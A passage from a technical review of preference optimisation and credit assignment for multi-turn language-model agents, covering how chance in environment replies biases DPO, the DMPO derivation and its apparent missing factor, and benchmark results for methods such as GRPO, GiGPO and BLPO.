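$$r(\tau)=V^*(s_1)+\sum_h\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+\sum_h\Big(V^*(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})\big]\Big),$$

where the last sum runs over the environment's replies. The first term is the same for both trajectories in a pair and cancels. The second is what DPO computes. The third is a remainder due to chance, which measures how much better or worse the replies were than expected. It is zero if the environment is predictable.

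Suppose the hotel task has a value of 3 at the start, and a sensible search raises the expected value to 5. The value then becomes 8 if the search finds a room and 2 if it doesn't. In both cases the agent responds well, which adds 1, so the final rewards are 9 and 3. The implicit rewards of the two actions are 2 and 1 in both attempts, because the agent acted equally well. The remainder is +3 in the first attempt and −3 in the second.

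A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would prefer the lucky attempt 99.8% of the time. If a dataset pairs the two attempts, their identical searches cancel out. DPO then makes the good response to finding a room more likely and the equally good response to not finding one less likely.

The remainder grows with the number of random replies. Xiong, Shi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 0.9, it is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. If each of forty replies shifted the value randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the remainder would typically be about 3.2, and the bound would be 12.6.

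### A good gamble that DPO learns to avoid

The Bradley–Terry formula is not linear in the rewards, so the remainder doesn't always cancel out over many pairs, even though it averages zero.

Let $\beta=1$, and suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The risky one pays 20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 6. The safe one always pays 4. Judges compare the outcomes and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they prefer the risky action with probability

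$$0.3\,\sigma(16)+0.7\,\sigma(-4)\approx 0.31.$$

DPO on the actions alone fits this frequency with a gap of $\log(0.31/0.69)\approx-0.79$ between the implicit rewards, but the true gap in mean reward is +2. The calculation uses exact frequencies, so more data would not correct this error.

If the reference model picks each action half the time, its average reward is 5. The optimal model would pick the risky action 88% of the time and earn 5.76. DPO's model picks it 31% of the time and earns 4.63, less than before training. This happens because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. A win by 16 points counts for hardly more than a win by 4, so the rare large reward cannot make up for the frequent small losses.

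The size of the rewards relative to the judges' randomness therefore matters. In the table, both payoffs are divided by the same number, so the risky action's mean stays 50% higher than the safe payoff.

| Risky payoff (30% chance) | Safe payoff | True gap in means | Risky action preferred | Gap that DPO fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | +2.0 | 31% | −0.79 |
| 10 | 2 | +1.0 | 38% | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 51% | +0.02 |
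| 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 53% | +0.12 |

When rewards are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so DPO gets the direction right but underestimates the gap.

Pass-or-fail tasks are also safer. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, and a developer pairs successful attempts with failed ones. Among the pairs that contain both actions, the better action is in the successful attempt 60% of the time, so DPO favours it. In the other 40%, the better action is in the failed attempt by chance. These pairs add noise but can't make DPO favour the worse action overall, provided the developer samples attempts at both in the same way.

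Training on the replies as well as the actions would cause the opposite error. Suppose the reference model predicts the payoffs accurately. DPO then treats "risky action, pays 20" as a single answer with a reward of 20, and its optimal model writes that answer nearly all the time. In deployment, however, the model controls only the action. Even if the risky action paid out once in a million attempts, this model would choose it about 90% of the time.

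The two-stage method can avoid both errors. A reward model whose input is the whole trajectory, including the reply, can learn rewards of 20, 0 and 4 from the same comparisons. An online algorithm then samples the risky action many times and averages its scores to 6. But if the reward model's input is only the actions, it will also learn a gap of −0.79.

### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong, Shi and colleagues apply the masked loss to mathematics problems, which a model has up to six turns to solve by writing Python code and reading the output. Putting the trajectory's probability directly into DPO gives the same loss, but their derivation shows that it is valid only if the environment is deterministic, which makes the chance remainder zero. This condition holds for most of these problems because the interpreter's output depends only on the code.

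They first fine-tuned each model on about 510,000 worked solutions with code. They then ran three rounds of preference training, each with different problems and 30 attempts per problem. Twenty attempts came from the current model and ten from the previous round's model, to make the data more varied. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. They also removed attempts in which the code had failed but the model gave the right answer, since it had probably memorised the answer.

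The table compares multi-turn DPO with continued fine-tuning on only the correct attempts, and with unmasked iterative DPO, which also trains on the interpreter's messages.

| GSM8K / MATH accuracy (%) | Gemma 1.1 7B | CodeGemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 / 46.1 | 77.3 / 46.4 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 84.1 / 51.0 |
| More fine-tuning on correct attempts | 79.2 / 47.3 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 84.2 / 52.6 |
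| Iterative DPO, no mask | 81.7 / 48.9 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 85.2 / 53.1 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Multi-turn DPO beats the version without the mask by 1.1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1 point and each MATH score about 0.7, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the consistency is fairly convincing. Xiong, Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to faulty code that produces long, strange error messages. A model that learns to predict such messages may get worse at reasoning.

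For Gemma 1.1, updating the reference model mattered more than masking. When they kept the original reference model throughout instead of replacing it with the latest model after each round, accuracy was 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, 4.0 and 3.2 points lower than with an updated reference. This was worse than DPO without the mask, and worse than the 81.5% and 49.1% that multi-turn DPO reached after its first round.

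These experiments support masking but provide no evidence about the chance remainder, because the researchers chose a task in which it is zero. The researchers warn that the loss is biased when the replies are random, as in a conversation with a person. They propose training a value network to estimate the remainder for each trajectory and adding the estimate to the margin in the loss.

This would work in the risky-action example. The remainder is $20-6=14$ when the gamble succeeds and $0-6=-6$ when it fails. If $g$ is the gap between the actions' implicit rewards, the corrected margins are $g+14$ and $g-6$. Setting $g=2$ gives 16 and −4, which are the true differences in reward, so the loss is lowest at the correct gap.

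However, the correction needs accurate values and a way to estimate the average over replies that didn't occur. DPO would again need an extra network, and Xiong, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction makes DPO harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. They left this method for future work.

The researchers prove a guarantee for random replies, but for a different algorithm. This algorithm fits one model of the rewards and another of the environment, then computes the best policy under both. It also uses a second agent to explore where these models are most uncertain. Under standard assumptions, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the algorithm can compute the best policy exactly, which isn't possible for a language model in a realistic environment. In the experiments, the researchers replaced this procedure with the masked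 loss and sampling from a mixture of models.

### DMPO: constraining the situations an agent visits

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO can't work over several turns because its partition function depends on the current state, and later states differ between the two trajectories. Their method, DMPO, changes the objective so that it has only one partition function.

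DPO's usual penalty compares the trained model's action probabilities with those of the reference model. DMPO instead compares how often each model visits a given state and takes a given action there. For a task with $T$ turns, numbered from zero, this discounted frequency is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}p_{T-1}(s,a)}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}},$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ is in state $s$ at turn $t$ and takes action $a$.

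The motivation comes from imitation learning. An agent that has learned only from an expert's trajectories can make a small mistake, reach a state the expert never did, and then choose almost at random. Limiting the change in its action probabilities gives it no guidance there, but a constraint on the states it visits favours actions that lead back to familiar ones.

The solution to the new objective has the same form as before:

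$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is now one constant for all states. Each turn's reward contains the term $\beta\log Z$, so a longer trajectory contains more of it. With $\gamma=0.9$, discounting leaves 4.1 copies in a trajectory of five turns and 6.5 in one of ten. Shi, Yuan and colleagues divide each trajectory's discounted total by this number, which leaves exactly one copy on each side, and the two cancel. The resulting margin is like DPO's, except that it multiplies the log-ratio at turn $t$ by

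$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, this weight falls from 1 to 0.15 over ten turns. Early actions get more weight because the probability of reaching any later state depends on all the actions that led there.

But the published formula appears to be missing a factor. The paper's own substitution gives $\gamma^t\phi(t,T)$, so the last of ten turns should have a weight of 0.06. The missing factor matters much more when $\gamma$ is small.

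| Turn out of ten | Published, $\gamma=0.9$ | With the factor, $\gamma=0.9$ | Published, $\gamma=0.1$ | With the factor, $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.90 | nearly 0 |

With the published weights, setting $\gamma=0$ gives every turn a weight of 1, so DMPO reduces to ordinary DPO on the whole trajectory. Shi, Yuan and colleagues state that it reduces to DPO on the first turn, which is true only with the extra factor.

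In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to the derivation for different reasons. They say that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the visit frequencies and again when adding up the rewards, and that it doesn't justify dividing by length. The complaint about length is fair, but the one about double counting is debatable, since the discount inside the visit frequencies cancels in their ratio, and discounting the rewards is an assumption about how judges compare trajectories.

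Their own method compares segments with equal numbers of turns, so the copies of $\log Z$ cancel without any division. But its derivation has a similar gap. For a segment of three turns, substituting the visit frequencies gives the turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas the final loss weights them equally.

### Does the partition function cancel?

DMPO's starting point seems to contradict the result in *From r to Q*. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also use a different normalising term for every state, the value $V^*(s)$, but the intermediate values cancel because each step's equation includes the next state's value.

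Shi, Yuan and colleagues instead consider the case where each turn has the single-turn solution, which doesn't include the next state's value, so the intermediate terms don't cancel. Their claim is correct for that formula, but the formula isn't the optimal solution for a task with several turns.

The intermediate values still cancel when later rewards are discounted, and the log-ratio at turn $t$ gets a weight of $\gamma^t$, the same form as temporal decay. Trajectories of different lengths can also be compared without dividing by length, because a finished trajectory has no remaining value. The original objective therefore already gives a valid loss for any number of turns if the environment is predictable. The obstacle in a random environment is the chance remainder, which changing the partition function doesn't remove.

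DMPO shares this problem, as the risky-action example shows. Each attempt in that example has only one action, so $\phi=1$, the loss is identical to DPO's, and the fitted gap is again −0.79. The environment's probabilities cancel when DMPO compares visit frequencies, but the formula for the optimum still requires more visits to lucky states, which the agent can't bring about.

The formula can assign visits in proportions that no agent can achieve, even when the environment's replies are predictable. Take a task of two turns with $\gamma$ close to 1, where every attempt earns 1 on the second turn and nothing on the first. With $\beta=1$, the formula assigns about 73% of visits to the second turn and 27% to the first. But every attempt has exactly one first turn and one second turn, so each must receive about half the visits.

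Shi, Yuan and colleagues concede the general point: they note that a state contains the whole history, which limits the visit frequencies an agent can achieve, and they call DMPO a good approximation. They also claim that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in dynamic environments with several turns. That may be true of the constraint on visits, but it is too strong for the usual objective, because the correction with a value network would be exact if the network's values were exact.

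### How DMPO performed

DMPO's main comparison with DPO used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary science experiments. The chosen trajectories came from experts, and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned model's own attempts. In this "noisy" setting, many of the rejected attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. Scores are average rewards over three runs, multiplied by 100.

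| Test | Llama 2, DPO | Llama 2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference was its 4.1-point loss on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Its average lead across the five tests was 0.4 points with Llama and 0.8 with Mistral. DMPO also had an extra setting to tune, $\gamma$, with ten candidate values.

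Removing the noisy attempts mattered more than changing the loss. With Llama 2, it raised DMPO's score from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. DMPO then beat ETO, which uses DPO on complete trajectories, by only 0.3 points on WebShop and 0.6 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, but by 3.9 on familiar ones. Ma, Kong and colleagues later compared the two losses on simulated social conversations, using the same data for both, and found practically no difference, with average scores of 5.43 for DMPO and 5.45 for ETO.

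DPO and DMPO differed most clearly in a test of long rejected trajectories. Shi, Yuan and colleagues sorted the noisy attempts on ScienceWorld into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the rejected trajectories got longer, DPO's performance fell quickly, while DMPO's held up. The researchers credit the length normalisation, but the test can't separate its effect from that of DMPO giving less weight to late turns, where an agent stuck in a loop repeats itself.

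Results from Ma, Kong and colleagues also suggest that long rejected trajectories are dangerous. When the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one, or the rejected had five and the chosen three, the trained models could no longer hold a normal conversation. When the chosen segment was longer instead, training didn't collapse, but the models did worse than those trained on segments of equal length. The researchers attribute this to the part of $\log Z$ that doesn't cancel. Likelihood displacement is at least as plausible an explanation, because a longer rejected segment makes DPO lower the probability of more tokens than it raises.

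On WebShop, the best $\gamma$ was small with noisy data and larger with clean data. Shi, Yuan and colleagues conclude that a small $\gamma$ helps by reducing the influence of late, noisy actions. This explanation holds if their code includes the missing factor. If the code uses the published weights, a small $\gamma$ instead weights all turns nearly equally.

None of these experiments varied how random the environment was, so DMPO's modest gains can't show whether it handles randomness better than DPO does.

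### Averaging over luck

A developer can reduce the effect of chance by repeating an action and comparing average outcomes. In the risky-action example, a judge could compare the safe payoff of 4 with the average payoff from several attempts at the gamble.

| Attempts averaged | Risky action preferred | Gap that DPO fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | −0.79 |
| 5 | 65% | +0.62 |
| 10 | 71% | +0.91 |
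| 100 | 85% | about +1.7 |

Five attempts are enough to correct the direction, though even a hundred leave the gap below its true value of 2. The rollouts that some step-level methods use to label actions can therefore average out some of the luck. This works only if the developer can return to the same state and try again, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website.

Keeping only the best of several attempts is a poor substitute. Suppose the gamble yielded 20 only 15% of the time, making its mean 3 and the safe action better. There would still be a 56% chance that the best of five attempts yielded 20, so a judge who saw only that attempt would usually prefer the gamble.

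Ma, Kong and colleagues recognise a related problem in conversations, where one session may score higher than another only because the other speaker behaved differently. They therefore generate the better session from just before a mistake instead of from the beginning. Both sessions then share all earlier replies, so the corresponding parts of the remainder cancel. Luck can still affect the sessions after that point, and keeping the best of five new sessions may partly select for it.

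*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) describes an online method that estimates the value of each turn in a conversation by sampling several continuations from it, which gets closer to an average over possible continuations. The paper also reports a drawback of judging by the final state. When successive questions are largely unrelated, the later ones add noise to the comparison, and the longer text takes more computation to process. Whether to judge the next state or the final one therefore depends on the task.

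Online reinforcement learning can define value as an average over the environment's possible replies. *RTPO* (2026), for example, defines the value of a turn as the expected return over the environment's possible next states. It also points out that a tool's reply depends on the agent's call, not the reasoning behind it. Two attempts that make the same call in the same situation therefore have the same expected future, even if the reasoning differs.

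Not all recent offline work deals with random replies. In *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more weight to turns where the reference model was less confident. They explicitly neglect random effects in their derivation and treat the environment's replies as deterministic, so they assume away the remainder that multi-turn DPO left unsolved in 2024.

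## Measured results on long agent tasks

Most tests of preference-trained agents use environments in which a program scores the final result. The number of actions allowed varies a great deal.

| Test | Task | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | Limit of 10, 15 or 30 |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out elementary science experiments in text | Reference solutions range from under 10 to more than 17 |
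| ALFWorld | Do household chores described in text | Limit of 30 or 50 |
| OSWorld | Complete tasks in ordinary desktop programs | Limit of 15 or 50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software | Limit of 200 |

Researchers choose these limits themselves, so two papers on the same test may allow different numbers of actions.

### DPO on complete attempts

ETO, a method from 2024, first teaches an agent to imitate successful attempts, then applies DPO to pairs of complete attempts, one successful and one failed. Wang, Ji and colleagues re-ran ETO on two models in *Beyond Policy Optimization* (2025). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after the DPO stage.

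| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 80.00 → 78.60 | 84.30 → 82.10 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 71.60 → 71.60 | 80.60 → 76.10 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 68.04 → 76.29 | 55.67 → 59.28 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 72.04 → 77.25 | 63.25 → 65.88 |
| WebShop | 88.00 → 90.00 | 94.50 → 94.00 |

DPO helped both models on ScienceWorld but did not raise any ALFWorld score. Over the five tests, Llama gained an average of 2.8 points and Qwen lost an average of 0.2. Llama's gain is close to the 2.5 points that Gao and colleagues found for DPO on complete trajectories.

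In a second experiment on ScienceWorld, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on reasoning written by larger models, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO, and both methods made it perform worse.

| Training | Familiar tasks (%) | Unfamiliar tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.29 | 77.73 |
| The same, then DPO | 73.71 | 73.46 |
| The same, then GRPO | 69.93 | 64.43 |

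Wang and colleagues conclude that a single reward at the end is too weak a signal for crediting so many actions. Their DPO results are thin evidence for this. The supervised and DPO percentages match test sets of 194 and 211 tasks, so the model solved 5 fewer familiar tasks and 9 fewer unfamiliar ones after DPO. That is a drop of 3.5 points over both sets, with a standard error of about 3 points if the supervised and DPO results are independent. After GRPO the model solved about 40 fewer tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance in the test. But poorly chosen training settings could cause such a drop as easily as the weak reward signal could, and the paper doesn't give the settings for either method.

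The two ScienceWorld results may also be less contradictory than they look. ETO started from a weaker model and raised its scores to 76.29% and 77.25%, about where the second experiment began. DPO may have had less room to improve the stronger model.

Wang and colleagues' own method reached 83.16% and 85.15%. It uses the final reward only to choose which attempts to keep for more fine-tuning. It also trains on new tasks generated by a larger model, which the DPO and GRPO runs did not use. The filtering stage alone added 3.8 points on familiar tasks and 5.5 on unfamiliar ones.

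### Computer use with 15 and 50 actions

In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to operate desktop programs. For each screenshot and instruction, they sampled ten next actions from the model, and GPT-4o scored them against the recorded correct action. One set of training pairs ranked the correct action above the model's low-scoring ones, and another ranked the model's higher-scoring actions above its lower-scoring ones. The benchmark scores are percentages of OSWorld's 369 tasks, averaged over three runs.

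| Training | Limit of 15 actions | Limit of 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91 | 8.83 |
| DPO, correct action preferred | 9.18 | 9.01 |
| DPO, model's own actions compared | 8.46 | 8.88 |
| DPO, both kinds of pair | 9.33 | 8.24 |

With 15 actions, the best DPO model had a relative gain of 35%, but this was only 2.4 percentage points, or about nine more tasks. With 50 actions, the largest gain was 0.18 percentage points, or less than one task.

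The last model may have done worse with a higher limit because of chance or the hardware failures that Luo and colleagues report in some of the 50-action runs. Both are more likely reasons than the one they suggest, which is that errors accumulate over longer attempts. Accumulated errors can't fully explain the result because the limit only determines when an attempt must stop. The model should behave the same way for its first 15 actions and solve nearly all the tasks it solved before. It could lose a success only by finishing a task, failing to stop, and then undoing its work.

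The more informative result is that the untrained model gained 1.9 points from the extra actions, while the DPO models gained almost nothing or lost ground. The labels in this experiment show only whether each action matches a recorded one, so they give credit for individual steps but don't reflect their later effects. An agent trained on them might start tasks better without learning to recover from mistakes, and the researchers did see agents repeat the same wrong action. But so few tasks were solved that this explanation is still a guess. The experiment also did not test DPO on complete trajectories.

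### Software repair with up to 200 actions

Multi-turn preference training also improved results on the test with the highest action limit. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that search a code repository, edit files and run tests. They fine-tuned each model on a stronger model's successful attempts, then trained it on pairs of complete attempts in which one repair passed the unit tests and the other failed.

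Their loss changes multi-turn DPO to keep the model's attempts varied. In ordinary DPO, two equally good answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. Yu and colleagues instead aim for

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\kappa}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $\kappa\approx0.91$ and $\beta=0.11$. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives ordinary DPO. If the reference model finds one correct repair 100 times as likely as another, the new target reduces that to 66 times. The effect is stronger for complete trajectories, whose probabilities differ far more. If one repair were $e^{50}$ times as likely as another, the exponent would reduce the ratio by a factor of about 94.

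The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, averaged over three runs. KTO is a related method that learns from individual attempts labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Then modified DPO | Then modified KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
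| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air 106B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 |

Plain multi-turn DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, though by less than the modified version did. A single pass or fail for each attempt was therefore enough for a useful improvement, even though each attempt involved many actions. Running 16 attempts and selecting one raised the modified-DPO model's score from 49.8% to 57.7%.

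The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the preference loss. The preference stage used different problems from the supervised stage, and Yu and colleagues did not test further fine-tuning on only the successful attempts at those problems. They also limited training sequences to 18,000 tokens, while attempts at test time could run to 131,072, so the loss may not have covered the later actions of the longest attempts.

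Yu and colleagues report that their best run solved 60.4% of the problems, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, an agent trained with online reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that offline preference training can be more effective. But the two agents started from different models, so the 1.6-point gap doesn't show which training method is more effective.

### GRPO shares one score too

Standard GRPO assigns credit coarsely, as DPO does, because it gives every action in an attempt the same score. Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so GRPO gives every action +1.62 in the two successful attempts and −0.54 in the six failures. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

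Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Outcomes to Actions* that GRPO became unstable as they allowed more turns, and its rewards sometimes collapsed suddenly. PPO stayed stable but learned more slowly, because its value model takes time to become accurate.

Their explanation is about what each algorithm subtracts from the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average at every turn, although the agent's chance of success changes along the way. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of answering a question. One search in three finds a useful page and raises the chance to 80%, while the others lower it to 5%. The table shows the average squared score after each kind of search. If the size of the gradient doesn't depend on the outcome, this average determines how noisy the updates are.

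| Amount subtracted | After a useful search | After a useless search |
|---|---|---|
| Current chance of success | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| Group average, 0.3 | 0.410 | 0.110 |
| Nothing | 0.800 | 0.050 |

Across both cases, subtracting the group average leaves about 2.5 times as much noise as subtracting the current chance of success. After a useless search, it leaves more noise than subtracting nothing. Jiang and colleagues grouped identical search results to estimate the real chances of success, and found that the gap between these and the group average could become much larger as they allowed more turns.

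The proposed method represents actions by meaning, so two wordings of the same search query get similar scores. It then favours actions that resemble those in successful attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 39.2% accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 34.7% for GRPO and 34.6% for PPO.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Several repairs from 2026 build on GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken after the same observation in different attempts. If the agent opened the fridge in one attempt and walked away from it in another, the difference between the later results is evidence of which action was better. The method's weakness is that the same observation can follow different histories.

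Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, handle this by giving more weight to attempts with a similar history. Let $G$ be the discounted reward from an action onwards and $G_j$ the same quantity for other attempts that reached the same observation. The first part of the action's credit is

$$G-\sum_j w_jG_j,$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and grow with similarity. Suppose an agent that is already holding an apple opens the fridge and later succeeds, for a reward of 1. Two other attempts reached the same closed fridge. One was also holding the apple and succeeded, and the other had not found it and failed. With equal weights, opening the fridge gets a credit of +0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it gets only +0.2, because the agent was already likely to succeed.

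The second part measures how much the estimated chance of success changes over the next two actions. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the credit is +0.3. Wandering between rooms leaves the estimate unchanged and gets no credit, even in an attempt that eventually succeeds. DPO's implicit reward would also equal a change in value if training reached the optimum, but this algorithm estimates that change directly from fresh attempts. Han and colleagues note that, because the estimates are discounted by 5% per action, this part also rewards simply being closer to the end of a successful attempt.

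With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two versions of the method beat GRPO by 16.6 and 21.6 points on ALFWorld and by 12.3 to 18.5 on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were 12.3 to 15.4 points on ALFWorld and 5.5 to 6.5 on WebShop. Replacing the similarity weights with equal ones lowered the smaller model's scores by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop, so most of the advantage over GRPO comes from other parts of the method.

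### Pooling experience across tasks

Eight attempts at one task contain few close matches, so *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also compares actions from different tasks. Hand-written rules convert the history into a stage of progress, such as not yet having the target object, and each action into its function, such as picking that object up. The method records how much better or worse each function did than the average in its original situation, and phases out results from older versions of the model. It gives less weight to comparisons with little or inconsistent evidence.

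In one example, the agent picked up a remote control it needed, but the action looked harmful based on the few attempts at that task. Agents in other tasks had done well after picking up the CDs or toilet paper they needed, and including this evidence made the action's credit positive. Late in training, 52.1% of all ALFWorld decisions got credit from the shared record even though attempts at the same task gave no guidance on them.

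The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The ALFWorld scores are for familiar tasks. HGPO is another extension of GiGPO that groups attempts by how much recent history they share. Chen and colleagues took the scores for the other four methods from an earlier paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 77.1 | 68.7 |
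| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 66.5 | 93.3 | 77.6 |
| HGPO | 92.8 | 71.5 | 95.4 | 78.5 |
| BLPO | 94.0 | 74.0 | 97.1 | 79.4 |

Simply comparing individual actions accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, GiGPO accounts for 17 of the 21 points gained over GRPO, and pooling across tasks adds little to HGPO. PPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model despite having a value model, so a mechanism for dividing credit helps only if its estimates are good.

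Pooling attempts across tasks matters in BLPO. When Chen and colleagues limited the shared record to attempts at the same task, ALFWorld success fell from 94.0% to 87.6%, below the 92.3% achieved without the record. The main drawback is that each new environment needs its own rules for progress and function, which are much easier to write for household chores than for software repair.

### When long failures dominate training

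How much a whole attempt should count is a separate question from how to divide credit within it. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) studies a common version of GRPO that turns each action into a separate training example. In one case it describes, an ALFWorld attempt succeeds in 14 turns and another fails after 50. Averaging over training examples gives a success rate of 22% rather than 50%. Averaging the loss over tokens as well gives the failed attempt 79.5% of the weight.

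Their correction counts each outcome once and gives every attempt the same total weight. The percentages below are consistent with a test set of 128 tasks, and each comes from a single training run.

| Test and model | GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| WebShop, 3B | 64.8 | 57.0 |

In ALFWorld, failed attempts usually run until the limit, so long attempts are mostly failures. In WebShop, successes and failures are closer in length, and the correction gave mixed results. Both parts of the correction seem necessary, since the smaller model's ALFWorld score fell to 38.3% when the researchers corrected only the success rate.

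Giving each attempt equal weight has the same drawback as averaging DPO's log-ratios over length. Each token in the 50-turn failure now counts about a quarter as much as a token in the 14-turn success, so a decisive mistake in a long attempt produces a weaker signal. Even with this correction, GRPO still gives every token in an attempt the same score.

### What changes along with the horizon

These repairs show that coarse credit substantially hurts online training on tasks of 15 to 50 actions. They don't show how much it hurts DPO, because none of the main comparisons for BLPO, Han and colleagues' method or the length correction includes DPO on complete trajectories. The DPO experiments with ETO also began with supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, while the GRPO experiments began with general instruction-tuned models.

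Tuning can matter as much as the algorithm. *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) adjusts GRPO's shared score according to how likely each action is under a copy of the model that has been given a successful attempt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, one setting scored 69.5% on ALFWorld, slightly below GRPO's 70.0%. That result alone would have suggested that adjusting credit for each action doesn't help, but a tighter limit on the adjustments raised the score to 83.6%.

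Longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. Wang and colleagues sorted ScienceWorld tasks by the length of the reference solution and found that most methods did much worse on the longer ones, but a longer experiment also tends to involve more objects and harder decisions. Software repair allows more actions than any other test here, yet it showed larger gains from preference training than computer use did, though the models, data and labels also differed. The OSWorld experiment kept the tasks fixed, but it changed only the step limit at test time, not the length of the attempts used for training. Jiang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of length by changing the number of turns allowed during training. However, extra turns also let the agent collect more information and lengthen its context, and the experiment compared GRPO with PPO, not with DPO.

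ALFWorld is becoming too easy to show differences in performance. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks without training on them, though it scored only 49.2% on WebShop.

### An experiment that would vary only the horizon

A suitable experiment would keep the difficult decisions the same and change only the number of actions. For example, an agent could make three decisions that determine success, such as which key to take, in tasks of 10, 20, 40 or 80 actions. Each remaining action would be a choice between two corridors that lead to the same room.

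The corridors need to offer a real choice. If the agent had only one possible action at these turns, it would soon become almost certain of it and the gradients there would be close to zero, so the longer tasks would add hardly any noise to the credit. With two equally good corridors, each attempt contains many choices that vary without affecting the result. The environment should also treat an invalid command at these turns as one of the two corridors. Otherwise, an agent that made a fatal error on 0.5% of routine actions would fail about a third of the 80-action tasks before reaching the end, and longer tasks would again be harder.

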